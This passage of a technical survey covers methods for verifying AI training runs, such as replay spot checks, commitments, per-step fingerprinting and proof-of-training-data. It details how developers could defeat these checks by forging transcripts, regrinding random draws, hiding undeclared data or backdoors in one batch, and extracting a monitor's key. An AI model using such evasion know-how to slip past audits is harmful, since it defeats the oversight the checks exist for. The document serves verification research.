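The verifier can try to improve its odds by replaying the steps that look most suspicious. The top-Q rule chose steps by the size of their updates, and a forger who knew the rule could defeat it. *ReplayAudit* adds random draws. The contractor reports the loss and the size of the update at every step, and the verifier ranks the steps by how unusual these figures are. The verifier then takes 80% of its draws at random from the top 15% of the ranking and the other 20% from the remaining steps.

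The researchers tested the ranking on 200-step fine-tuning runs of a model with 7 billion weights, each with five false steps. They calculated how many draws a verifier would need for a 90% chance of selecting at least one false step. Uniform sampling needs 74 draws. When the false steps used four times the agreed learning rate, the ranking reduced that to 19. When the contractor had skipped the updates, the ranking reduced it to 33 in one run but raised it to 92 in the other two.

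A verifier doesn't know which cheat to expect, so it can't tell whether the ranking will help. The contractor can also report ordinary-looking figures for a false step, which the verifier will discover only if it happens to draw that step. The ranking may save work, but any guarantee has to come from steps drawn without regard to the ranking.

Checking a drawn step can also take more than one step of replay, because the verifier has to start from the last checkpoint before it. With a checkpoint every g steps, checking a random step takes (g + 1)/2 steps of replay on average. In one 100-step test with checkpoints every five steps, the verifier found a false report at the eighth drawn step, after replaying 34 steps. This took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. In a longer run, replay would take a smaller share of the training time.

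### Committing before the draw

The sampling bound holds only if the prover has fixed every segment before learning which ones the verifier will replay. A prover who already knows the selection can train honestly on those segments and invent the rest. The prover therefore has to publish a commitment to all the checkpoints, batches and settings before anyone selects the segments, and only then hand over the files for the selected ones. *OVIG* also follows this order.

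The draw also has to be unpredictable. If only the verifier needs convincing, it can use its own random numbers, as the clients do in Jin and colleagues' system. But outsiders can't tell whether such a draw was fair, since the verifier could have agreed with the prover to pick honestly computed segments. A public source of randomness solves this. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the hash of the next block on a blockchain. Another option is a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random value at fixed times.

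*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a sampling protocol built on a beacon called drand. Every three seconds, a network of computers jointly produces a digital signature, and its hash is the random value. No group of these computers smaller than a set threshold can predict or change the value. The prover sends its commitment to several independent servers, which record when it arrived, and the beacon value from two rounds later selects the items. The draw is fair as long as fewer computers than the threshold collude and at least one of the servers that the verifier requires is honest. The protocol is meant for audits of private data sets, but it would work the same way on a list of committed training segments.

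A prover could still repeat the draw until it gets a favorable one. Changing a random string in the record changes the commitment, and therefore the draw, without any further training. The prover could register many commitments to the same false transcript and present only one whose draw missed the false parts. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, ten of 1,000 items are bad and 10% are drawn. A single draw misses all ten bad items 35% of the time, but with five draws, at least one misses them all 88% of the time. To prevent this, the parties agree on a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one commitment under that name. The verifier must also ask the servers what they received. Otherwise, the prover could abandon an unfavorable draw, blame a network failure and start again under another name.

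The verifier must also treat a segment as false if the draw selects a checkpoint that the prover claims to have lost. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could claim to have lost any checkpoint that would expose it. Honest provers therefore need good backups, because the same rule applies to checkpoints they really lose.

The committed segments must also form one continuous run ending at the submitted model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their system, SciCheck, doesn't yet require this, so a scientist could commit to an honest run and submit a different model. The verifier can close this gap by comparing the hash of the weights at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next, and the last hash with that of the submitted model. This takes little computation because the verifier can check every segment without replaying any of them.

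### Drawing while training continues

The verifier can most safely draw the segments to check after training ends, but the prover then has to keep every checkpoint until the draw. SciCheck saves space by having the verifier draw at the end of each epoch. The prover commits to that epoch's checkpoints, learns which segments the verifier drew, and deletes the checkpoints outside them. In tests, this reduced the prover's storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

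Nguyen and colleagues found a flaw in this arrangement. Because the total number of draws is fixed, once all of them have appeared, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can invent it. If a run has ten random draws, the last one falls on average 10/11 of the way through, leaving about 9% of the run open to forgery. They suggest deciding independently whether to replay each segment, with the same probability for each. The scientist then can't use earlier draws to predict later ones, although the number of replays will vary from run to run.

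Early checks can also reveal the client's checking strategy. In Jin and colleagues' system, the provider can see when the trusted environment is busy and may learn from this how often the client checks and which kinds of block it prefers. The provider can then cheat where checks seem rare. The researchers recommend waiting until training has finished before checking, whenever possible. A client who can't wait should choose blocks uniformly at random or change its strategy often.

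### What training statistics miss

SciCheck tests whether a verifier can recognise false training from summary statistics, which would make replays unnecessary. The verifier trains a reference model to the same specification and records statistics for each gradient, such as its length and how consistently its entries point the same way. It then uses these statistics to train a second model, the judge, to recognise honest training. The scientist submits the same statistics, and the verifier uses the judge to check them for anomalies. Separately, the verifier spot-checks the run by replaying ten random segments of 50 steps each.

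Nguyen and colleagues evaluated SciCheck on 2,700 training runs of three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. In the dishonest runs, the trainer flipped the signs of some gradient entries, corrupted some of the training data, or stopped early and invented the rest of the record. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of cheats that SciCheck caught with the share of its rejections that were correct. A perfect score is 1, and rejecting every run would have scored 0.40. SciCheck scored 0.966 on a classifier for particle-physics data, 0.906 on an image classifier, and 0.976 on an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them.

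The spot checks alone did as well as the full system on two of the networks and slightly better on the image classifier, where the statistics caused false alarms. The statistics did catch strong sign-flipping. Flipping the signs of a share f of the gradient's entries reduces the consistency measure to about (1 − 2f)² of its value in an honest run, so flipping 30% reduces it to about 16%.

But the statistics barely helped to detect invented training. The forger filled the gap in the record with copies of genuine statistics plus a little noise. The researchers tried three statistical detectors on pairs of one forged run and one honest run, and none picked out the forged run more than 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge also relies on figures the scientist supplies, so a scientist could submit the statistics of a separate honest run.

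The spot checks let through roughly as many invented runs as the sampling formula predicts.

| Share of the run invented | Predicted maximum that pass, (1 − s)¹⁰ | Measured share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% is for the image classifier, where 22 of 45 invented runs passed. In 21 of them, the verifier drew none of the invented segments. In the other, the verifier drew the segment in which training had stopped. The scientist had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, and its relative error of 0.58 was below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. The formula doesn't account for partly genuine segments.

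Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. The reference run took most of that time, while replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The verifier also uses the reference run to set the tolerance for replays, but a much shorter run would probably be enough. On these results, a verifier with access to checkpoints would do better to drop the statistical judge and use some of the time saved to draw and replay more segments. Catching 95% of runs that are 10% invented would take 29 segments instead of ten.

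### Fingerprinting every step

*Training Witnesses* avoids storing a long series of checkpoints by checking steps as they happen. A program on the trainer's own machine fingerprints the weights before and after every step, and hashes the batch and the optimizer state. From these values and a secret key, it computes a pseudo-random number that determines whether it replays the step immediately, which happens with 1% probability. It then signs a record of the step and replaces the signing key. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter a record without breaking all the later ones.

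To make a fingerprint, the program multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q that has fewer columns, then hashes the result, θQ. The columns of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. This is much faster than saving the weights, and anyone with the final model can repeat the calculation and find the matching record in the chain. If Q has l columns, changing l or fewer weights in one row of θ always changes the fingerprint, but changing more than l may not.

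For a language model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The timing of the draws is also sound, because the program makes an independent draw for each step only after recording that step's result, so the trainer learns nothing useful from earlier draws.

Security then depends on the program, which its developers obfuscated by scrambling its code to make the secret key hard to find and the behaviour hard to change. A trainer who extracted the key could work out beforehand which steps the program would replay and put false steps elsewhere. The program also runs in the same Python process as the trainer's code, and the researchers describe their protection of that process as best effort. The security proofs assume a cryptographically secure link between the program and the record, but the fast version uses obfuscation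 instead.

The researchers asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a valid transcript, and it hadn't succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence that forging is hard, since a developer with a valuable secret could spend months trying. The researchers also say they haven't done a full professional security audit. The method seems reasonable for its first use, a public leaderboard of research models, but a regulator would need much more confidence in the program.

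The detection tests have a different weakness, which is that the researchers spread their changes evenly over the run. Replaying 1% of the steps caught nearly every case in which they added, removed or replaced enough data for a meaningful poisoning attack. If a trainer adds 459 undeclared sequences, each in a different step, replaying 1% of the steps has a 99% chance of catching at least one, but the chance falls to 1% if the trainer puts them all into one large batch.

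By the same arithmetic, the number of attempts a cheat needs depends on how many steps are false. The researchers write that, with 1% of steps checked, a cheat would need about 100 full training runs on average to get one past the verifier. That is true if each run has about 459 false steps, but with ten false steps, about 90% of first attempts would succeed.

The formal guarantee is also weak against a trainer who edits the weights without changing the fingerprint. When the program replays a step, it compares the fingerprints, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. Suppose Q has 100 columns and the model has 2 billion weights. A trainer could edit 101 weights without changing the fingerprint or the optimizer state. The program would find the edit only if it replayed that step and picked one of those weights, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

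Experiments on a model with 100 million weights were more reassuring. The researchers searched for changes that would alter the model's behaviour without altering the fingerprint, but all the changes they report altered the fingerprint too. In exact arithmetic, though, some of them would not have done so. Rounding probably made these changes detectable, and a more careful attacker might be able to correct for it.

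### Storing checkpoints for a 405-billion-weight model

A verifier who replays segments after training needs checkpoints saved to disk. *ReplayAudit* lists what each checkpoint must contain: the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random-number generator, the step count, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data.

Only the weights and the running averages take up much space. For Llama 3.1 405B, the weights take up 810 GB in 16-bit numbers. Meta used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that keeps two running averages per weight. In 32-bit numbers, these averages add 3.24 TB, for a total of 4.05 TB. If the training software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, an exact replay needs that copy instead of the 16-bit one, and the total rises to 4.86 TB.

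Meta's learning-rate schedule for the main phase of training covered 1.2 million steps. The table is based on that many steps and a size of 4.05 TB per checkpoint. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB.

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Weights only | With optimizer state | Share of the run in 44 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200,000 | 972 PB | 4,860 PB | 0.004% |
| 100 | 12,000 | 9.7 PB | 48.6 PB | 0.37% |
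| 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.97 PB | 4.9 PB | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 120 | 0.10 PB | 0.49 PB | 37% |

The last column shows how much of the run the verifier must replay for a 99% chance of detection when 10% of the segments are false. With only 120 segments, 37 draws would be enough, because each draw noticeably shrinks the pool of unchecked segments. The same column gives the chance of finding a single false step, since a random draw is equally likely to cover any part of the run. Saving checkpoints more often therefore reduces the replay needed to detect widespread cheating, but the chance of finding one false step depends only on the total amount of replay.

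An interval of 1,000 steps looks like a workable compromise. Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, according to Meta's model card. Replaying 3.7% of that training would take about three days on 16,384 GPUs of the same type, or about seven weeks on 1,000.

Selecting segments to check while training is still under way would reduce storage. Suppose the developer commits every 10,000 steps, each segment has an independent 3.7% chance of being selected, and the developer deletes checkpoints once they are no longer needed. It would have to keep about ten recent checkpoints and two for each of roughly 44 selected segments, which would take about 0.4 PB instead of 4.9 PB. The chance of catching a run with 10% false segments would still be 98.9%.

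Larger batches also reduce the number of checkpoints, because training on the same data takes fewer steps. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) lists a recent open model trained with batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. At that size, the 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 165,000 steps, and the storage needed at each interval in the table would fall to about a seventh. But each step would use six times as much data as Meta's 16-million-token steps, so a single false step could do more damage.

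### Checking every step

An auditor must replay every step to be sure of finding a single false one. Donaghy and colleagues designed their model, Open-1B, so that many independent auditors can share this work. They trained its 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens in about 85,000 steps, and published a hash for every step, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and all of the training data. They used RepOps, the library that fixes the order of additions. RepOps previously supported only one GPU per party, but this run used 48. An auditor can replay a step on a consumer GPU or even an ordinary processor, and the result should match the published hash.

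This removes the uncertainty of sampling if auditors eventually check every step and report honestly, but it takes a lot of computation. Training was about five times slower than with optimised software, and computing the hashes added another six seconds to each step. Auditors have to use the same slow operations, so checking the whole run takes at least as much computation as the training did. At the measured speeds, one H100 GPU would need about 15 minutes per step, and an auditor whose step falls between two checkpoints would presumably also have to replay the steps before it. The method also depends on publishing the data and the weights. A developer who wants to keep them secret can't divide the checking among volunteers, and would need a trusted verifier with enough computing power to repeat the entire run.

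## Can a transcript misstate which data the model was trained on?

An auditor who replays every step of a run can confirm that the recorded batches lead to the recorded weights. But other batches might have led to almost the same weights. If so, a developer can swap them into the record after training and claim the model was trained on data it never used, which is called data forging. Unlike the model thief in the earlier attacks, who had only the final weights and had to invent the intermediate ones, the developer has all the real weights and changes only the batches recorded with them.

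### Replacing batches after training

A training step updates the weights using the average gradient of a batch, so two batches with the same average gradient have the same effect, even if they contain different data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, used this to challenge claims of machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Developers may need to do this because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people withdraw permission to use their data. The surest method is to retrain without the data, and a developer might offer a transcript of the retraining as proof. The paper points out that the developer could produce this transcript without retraining, by replacing each batch that contained the withdrawn record with one that gives nearly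 the same update and leaving every checkpoint unchanged.

Large batches make this easier. Let u be the update from a batch of b randomly drawn examples, μ the average update over all possible examples, and σ² the total variance of the update from a single example. Averaging over b examples divides the variance by b, and Chebyshev's inequality then gives

P(‖u − μ‖ ≥ r) ≤ σ²/(b·r²)

If two batches are both within r of μ, they are within 2r of each other. As b grows, almost any batch can therefore replace almost any other. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer who can choose the batch size and keep drawing new data can extend almost any data set so that it can be forged from an entirely separate one, at any tolerance above zero.

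*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) still treats this theorem as a fundamental limit on proving that data was never used, and describes the two training paths as identical. However, the theorem shows only that the paths are within a tolerance r of each other, and it can require very large batches. If single-example updates have a standard deviation of 0.01 and r is 10⁻⁶, the bound guarantees nothing until the batch size b exceeds 100 million.

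A forger can get an error below the bound by searching for a suitable batch. Thudi and colleagues tested this with LeNet-5 on MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits. For each step that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the batch whose update was closest to the recorded update. With batches of 1,000 images, the ℓ₂ distance between the two updates was about 10⁻⁶. When they restricted the search to 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error was still below 10⁻⁴, so a small part of a data set may be enough to forge updates that used much of the rest.

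### Denying that a record was used

A membership inference attack estimates from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. Someone might use the result in court as evidence that a company trained a model on their medical scan. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) proposed that the company could respond with a "proof of repudiation", a forged transcript in which training on the same data without that record produces the same model.

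Forging a separate transcript for every record would take a lot of computation, so Kong and colleagues let many records share the same replacement batches. By their formula, sharing them takes about 1,700 times fewer gradient computations for a set of 50,000 records. They also extended the attack to training that flips images at random or uses momentum, which carries part of each update into the next.

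Researchers testing five membership inference attacks could produce valid proofs for at least 98.8% of MNIST records and 87.8% of CIFAR-10 records. A proof counted as valid if the forged model was close to the original and membership inference produced the same result for both. This standard is looser than replay at a tight tolerance, where a verifier with the transcript can compare the weights directly instead of relying on an outside test of the model's behaviour.

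The method fails for unusual records. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression with one example per batch, where the gradient for an example x with label y is

(p − y)·x

and p is the predicted probability. The gradient points along x itself, so if x lies outside the space spanned by all the other examples, none of them can reproduce its effect. With larger models and batches the argument is informal, but the difficulty is similar: no combination of ordinary images has quite the same gradient as a strange one. People with distinctive data may therefore find it easier to hold a developer to account than people whose data resembles everyone else's.

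### How do forging errors compare with hardware noise?

Neither group measured how much honest replays differ, so their results don't show whether a careful verifier would accept the forgeries. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues compared forgeries with honest replays in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four small models with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, recorded every step, and replayed each step ten times. They then ran the published forging attacks on the same records. The table covers three number formats, and the last two use 16 bits. Bfloat16 keeps fewer significant digits than float16 and is common in large-scale training.

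| Number format | Largest honest error | Error when forging a whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | about 10⁻⁶ | at least 10,000 times larger |
| float16 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | at least 10,000 times larger |
| bfloat16 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | about 100 times larger |

A verifier who knows the honest error would easily catch these forgeries. It's harder when the forger has to replace only one example in a batch. If g and g′ are the gradients of the old and new examples, the swap changes the result of the step by

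η · ‖g − g′‖/b

which shrinks as the batch grows. In these tests, the errors ranged from about ten times the honest noise to nearly 100,000 times. In bfloat16, with one example replaced in a batch of 100, some were no larger than the noise.

How easily a forger could replace an example depended largely on how well the model already predicted it. A well-predicted example has a tiny gradient, so the forger can replace it with any other well-predicted example. Early in training, when losses are high, good replacements are scarce. A forger who wants to remove an image from a 20-epoch run has to replace it 20 times, including in the first epoch. Many language models are trained on most of their text only once, so the forger would have only one step to falsify, possibly late in training.

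The verifier also has to know the right tolerance. For LeNet-5, honest replays differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same GPU and 10⁻⁷ between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. With deterministic settings, the difference was zero on the same GPU but 10⁻⁶ between the two. A verifier that tested only its own GPU and set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ would reject honest provers who used the other. If it allowed 10⁻⁶ to be safe, it would accept errors about as large as those in Thudi and colleagues' best forgeries. The tolerances of 0.7 and 10 in the work on the original PoL protocol were for another network and longer segments, but they suggest how much room for forgery a careless verifier could leave.

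In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to do without a tolerance. They found conditions that a verifier can check quickly at a given checkpoint. If the conditions hold, no other set of training examples gives the same update. They held at every checkpoint the team sampled. In a 2023 talk about this work, Baluta presented the test as a way for courts to settle disputes over copyrighted training data.

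This result applies to a verifier who accepts no error, which requires the original seeds, software and hardware. Suliman and colleagues consider that reasonable for high-stakes uses such as medical models but unrealistic in general. They also note that the analysis covers only attacks that draw replacements from the existing data set, so a forger who invents new examples might still find an exact match.

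### Can two batches give exactly the same gradient?

For batches of one example, Suliman and colleagues prove that an exact match is impossible in fully connected networks, where each unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the previous one. In a network with a single layer, for example, the gradient for the bias terms is e, the vector of prediction errors for each class. The gradient for the weights contains the product of every input value and every entry of e. Dividing the weight gradients by the corresponding entries of e recovers the input exactly, and the only negative entry of e identifies the label, so two different examples can't have the same gradient.

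With larger batches, the gradient is an average and no longer pins down each input. Suppose each example has d input values, the batch has b examples, and the first hidden layer has d₁ units. Suliman and colleagues prove that infinitely many altered batches have exactly the same gradient as the original if

d·b > d₁·(d + b)

The left side is the number of values the forger can change, and the right side is the number of constraints those changes must satisfy. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with 100 hidden units, the condition holds for batches of 115 images or more.

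Finding such a batch is easy if the pixels can take any value. In one example with 32 digits and 8 hidden units, the researchers matched the gradient to within about 10⁻⁷. But real pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and nobody knows an efficient way to find a match using only those values. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. A verifier should at least check that every declared example is valid data. A forger would seem to have even less freedom with text, since each token must come from a fixed vocabulary and the passage should also make sense to a reader.

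*The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the volume of data space that could be used to forge a given training step, but converting that volume into a probability requires an assumption about how the data is distributed. *zkUnlearner* (2025) defines forgery broadly enough to let the replacement batch differ in size from the original, so the verifier should also require the prover to use the recorded batch size.

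### What does proof-of-training-data require?

All of this work assumes that the developer trains first and decides what to claim afterwards. Choi and colleagues designed proof-of-training-data (PoTD) to prevent developers from choosing their claims after training.

Unlike PoL, PoTD must also guard against forgeries that take more computation than honest training, because a developer hiding forbidden data may be willing to use the extra computation. It must be sound, meaning that it rejects a false data set with high probability whatever feasible method the forger uses, and complete, meaning that it accepts an honest transcript with high probability.

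Choi and colleagues break this down into two conditions. The first, uniqueness, is that the prover can't find a second data set that would lead to the same final weights through valid training. Replaying the training can't expose such a substitution, because every step in the second transcript would be genuine, so the protocol has to restrict in advance which training runs count as valid. The second condition, faithfulness, is that the verifier can detect a series of checkpoints that didn't come from training on the declared data. Choi and colleagues offer methods for both but don't prove that they always work, and they describe the result as a toolkit of heuristics.

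### Deriving the seed from the data

For uniqueness, the prover has to compute its random seed from the data set itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins strings, and r is a 32-bit number that the prover chooses so it can run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The verifier repeats the calculation and checks that both match the transcript. It can do this with the hashes of the examples rather than the examples themselves, but the generator must give the same numbers on different chips, which Srivastava and colleagues found isn't guaranteed.

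Suppose a developer has trained on a million documents and wants to remove one from the record. Removing it changes the seed, the starting weights and the position of every other document. The real checkpoints no longer fit the claimed starting weights. To make them fit the new order, the developer would have to account for them using different documents in nearly every batch, and Suliman and colleagues found that replacing whole batches produces by far the largest errors. The developer can try about 4.3 billion seeds by varying r, but that number is negligible compared with the possible orders of even a hundred documents.

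The seed also blocks two of the attacks on PoL. The verifier knows what every starting weight should be, so a forger can't use Zhang and colleagues' method of arranging random values to resemble the stolen model. The forger also can't design a batch to push the model in a chosen direction, because changing the batch changes the seed, and therefore the weights the batch acts on. Data that pushes a model the same way from almost any weights would get around this, but Choi and colleagues know of no method for making it.

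A forger could still try many seeds, hoping that honest training from one of them produces the desired weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for neural networks. Renumbering the units in a hidden layer changes the list of weights but not what the network does, and a layer with 1,000 units can be renumbered in 1,000! ways, a number with 2,568 digits. Common ways of drawing starting weights favour none of these numberings, and neither does gradient descent, so training is equally likely to end at any of them. If the resulting weight vectors are far apart, training from a random start has almost no chance of ending near a particular one.

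That last condition is an assumption that can fail. A linear model with enough data ends up near the same weights from any initialization, as does a network trained on data whose labels are all zero, if its weights always shrink to zero. Choi and colleagues leave the question of which networks satisfy the condition to future work.

### Matching checkpoints to recent data

The seed determines the order in which the developer should have used the data. The verifier still needs evidence that the developer followed that order, and replaying the whole run would take too much computation. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly overfits the data it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should fit the data segment it was just trained on unusually well. Checking for this takes less computation than a full replay.

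They measure this with a simple score. For an example d and a checkpoint W,

M(d, W) = (average loss on validation data) − (loss on d)

where the validation data are examples that the developer held out of training. The seed determines which ones, so the developer can't pick convenient examples. Suppose the average validation loss is 3.20 and the loss on a certain passage is 3.05. The score for that passage is then 0.15. The jump in the score over segment i is

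Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

and it should be large for passages in that segment and small for the rest.

To test the data order, the verifier computes the median jump for training examples drawn from the whole run. It then draws examples from the segment being checked and counts how many have a jump above that median. If the declared order were unrelated to the checkpoints, each example would have a 50% chance of exceeding the median, and 65 or more out of 100 would do so less than 0.2% of the time. The verifier can combine the counts from all the checkpoints, so it needs only a few examples from each.

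A related test estimates how much of the declared data the developer left out. Let F be the share of a group of examples whose jump falls within the lowest 10% for validation data, so that F is about 10% for the validation examples themselves. If the developer skipped a fraction κ of a segment, the skipped examples should behave like validation examples, and

F(segment) = (1 − κ)·F(trained) + κ·F(validation) ≥ κ·F(validation)

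Dividing by F(validation) gives an upper limit on κ:

κ ≤ λ = F(segment)/F(validation)

If 0.3% of a segment's examples fall in the lowest tenth, the developer skipped at most about 3% of the segment. If 5% do, up to half of it could be missing. A high λ gives the verifier a reason to replay the segment, but it doesn't prove that anything is missing, because the model may have learned little from some examples.

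### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving 18 checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. They also used Pythia, a family of language models for which the research group EleutherAI published the checkpoints and the exact data order. In the honest GPT-2 run, the average score for each segment was highest at the checkpoint saved immediately after training on it, then gradually declined. The same pattern appeared when they trained the model on all of its data twice.

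The effect was clearer in larger models. In the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, it was visible when the researchers sampled only 0.1% of the data. It weakened late in training, as the learning rate fell. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, trained and untrained examples overlapped closely at the last 18 checkpoints.

They then simulated three kinds of false transcript:

- **Glued runs.** The record switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at that point, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of having trained on the earlier segments.
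- **Interpolated checkpoints.** After the fifth checkpoint, the rest of the record was a series of points on a straight line to the final model. The researchers could space these points so that the validation loss fell smoothly, as in an honest run. But the invented checkpoints didn't fit their own segments best, which was clear from 1% of the data. The result was the same for the largest Pythia model.
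- **Omitted data.** The developer skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. In 20 repetitions using 1% of the data, λ separated honest segments from all three. It also gave a tight limit for honest segments of the two larger Pythia models, but not for the smallest.

A forger could repair interpolated checkpoints by training each one briefly on its declared segment. Choi and colleagues expect this to move the weights noticeably further and so reveal the forgery, but they didn't test it.

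With a 1% sample, these tests take 1.3% of the computation used in training, not counting any replay. The verifier computes losses for four groups of examples per segment, each equal to 1% of the segment, and computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step, which gives 4 × 1%/3. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would be about 410,000 GPU-hours, or 25 hours on the cluster that trained it. The tests could probably use much less computation for such a large model, because the number of examples needed for a reliable count doesn't grow with the length of the segment.

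### Undeclared data

The memorization test can only score examples that the verifier has. If a developer trains on a secret data set in addition to everything it declares, every checkpoint will still fit its declared segment.

Choi and colleagues confirmed this by adding either 50% more web text or 5% more text from the code-hosting site GitHub to one of the 18 segments of the GPT-2 run. The memorization scores looked the same as in the honest run. The extra training did move the weights further than usual, causing a spike in the distance between checkpoints. When the researchers replayed the segment with only the declared data, the result was clearly further from the recorded checkpoint than hardware noise could explain. In the smallest Pythia model, replay also exposed an addition of only 1/32 to a segment's data.

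Replay can detect secret data because it tests whether the declared data is sufficient to explain the update, but the verifier has to replay an altered segment. Without a spike to show which segment to check, a verifier who replayed two of the 18 at random would have an 11% chance of finding a single altered one. Developers could avoid the spike in several ways. They could leave out as much declared data as they secretly add, although the omission test might detect this. They could use a lower learning rate than they reported while training on the secret data. Or they could add some secret data to every segment so that none stands out, but replaying any segment would then expose them.

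The seed gives little protection against a developer who plans before training to misstate the data. Such a developer can derive the seed from the declared data, train in the resulting order, and put one forbidden document in one batch, leaving the rest of the transcript true. In a batch of 16 million tokens, like those Meta used, a document of 8,192 tokens makes up about one two-thousandth of the data, so it hardly changes the update. Suliman and colleagues found forging errors closest to hardware noise in this situation. An exact replay of that step should expose the difference, but a random selection of steps to check would probably miss it.

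Choi and colleagues designed their protocol to catch false claims about a substantial fraction of the training data. They accept that it can't detect small additions and therefore can't yet rule out copyright violations or the insertion of a backdoor. It's much better suited to checking that a developer didn't add a large collection of software exploits than to checking that the developer never used a particular novel.

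### Training before the declared start

A developer could also hide data by using it before the transcript begins. It might train a model on forbidden data, present the resulting weights as a random initialization, and then record the rest of the training accurately. Every recorded segment would pass a replay, and every checkpoint would fit its declared data.

The original PoL protocol checks for hidden earlier training with a statistical test of the starting weights, but Zhang and colleagues' rearranged values pass that test and might preserve some of what the trained model had learned. Seeded starting weights rule out hidden earlier training completely, as long as the verifier checks them exactly. If the developer openly starts from an existing model, a seed can't show how that model was trained, so the verifier needs a transcript for it too.

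The developer's remaining option is to begin with the correct random weights and switch to the secretly trained model later. In such a glued run, a single false segment can conceal months of undeclared training, and random replays would probably miss it. The verifier therefore has to measure the distance between every pair of consecutive checkpoints and check for loss of earlier memorization. Both checks take much less computation than replay. If the developer spreads the switch over many segments to make it less visible, random replays will probably find at least one of them. Detection is hardest when the secret training moved the model only a moderate distance and the developer can hide the move in a few segments.

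### Later evidence on memorization tests

Choi and colleagues tested only language models, the largest with 1 billion weights. They simulated four attacks, two already known and two of their own. The only later test against an adaptive attacker is in *OVIG*, where the contractor who adds a small push to each gradient got past PoTD in at least one setting. That contractor trains on all the declared data, so its checkpoints should show the expected memorization. *Training Witnesses* makes the same objection about undeclared data and instead lets a verifier ask whether a given sample appears in a signed record of the batches.

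*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) adds support for the underlying effect. It uses the order of a developer's training data to test whether someone else's model derives from the developer's own, and reports that this works for models of various sizes and training methods. It answers a different question from PoTD, and its tests need either a lot of text from the other model or several newly trained models for comparison. But the results suggest that the order of the data leaves a trace in models well beyond GPT-2 and Pythia.

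It also suggests that a developer who won't reveal its whole data set could reveal the order of one part, such as its Wikipedia articles, and let an outsider run the test on that. This would be enough to show that the two models are related, but a PoTD verifier needs the complete list of hashes to check the seed, and the actual data for any segment it replays. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests combining replay with memorization tests in a data centre that both sides trust. The prover would supply the transcript there, and the verifier would compare it with snapshots of the weights taken from individual chips during training. These snapshots would be harder for the prover to invent afterwards.

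## Can a cryptographic proof replace spot checks?

An auditor who replays part of a training run has to see the data and weights for that part, and learns little about the rest. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove both limits. This cryptographic method lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and the statement can cover every step of the run. A company, or a state that distrusts its treaty partners, could then prove how it trained a model without showing anyone the weights. But proving every step of a large model's training takes far too much computation, and the most detailed proposal for such models still relies on spot checks.

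### What the prover proves

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) formally defined the idea in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. The prover publishes one commitment to the data set and another to the finished model. It then proves that it knows a data set and a model that match these commitments, and that a stated training algorithm produces that model from that data set. The verifier knows the algorithm, including the batch size, the learning rate and the number of steps, but never sees the data or the weights.

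Compared with replay, a cryptographic proof moves the work from the verifier to the prover. The arithmetic in the proof is exact, so the verifier doesn't need a tolerance. The prover can also reuse the commitments later, for example to prove that a particular answer came from the committed model.

### One training step as a list of equations

Proof systems work with whole numbers in a finite field, so they keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Their basic operations are addition and multiplication, so the prover has to express each training step as equations that use only these two.

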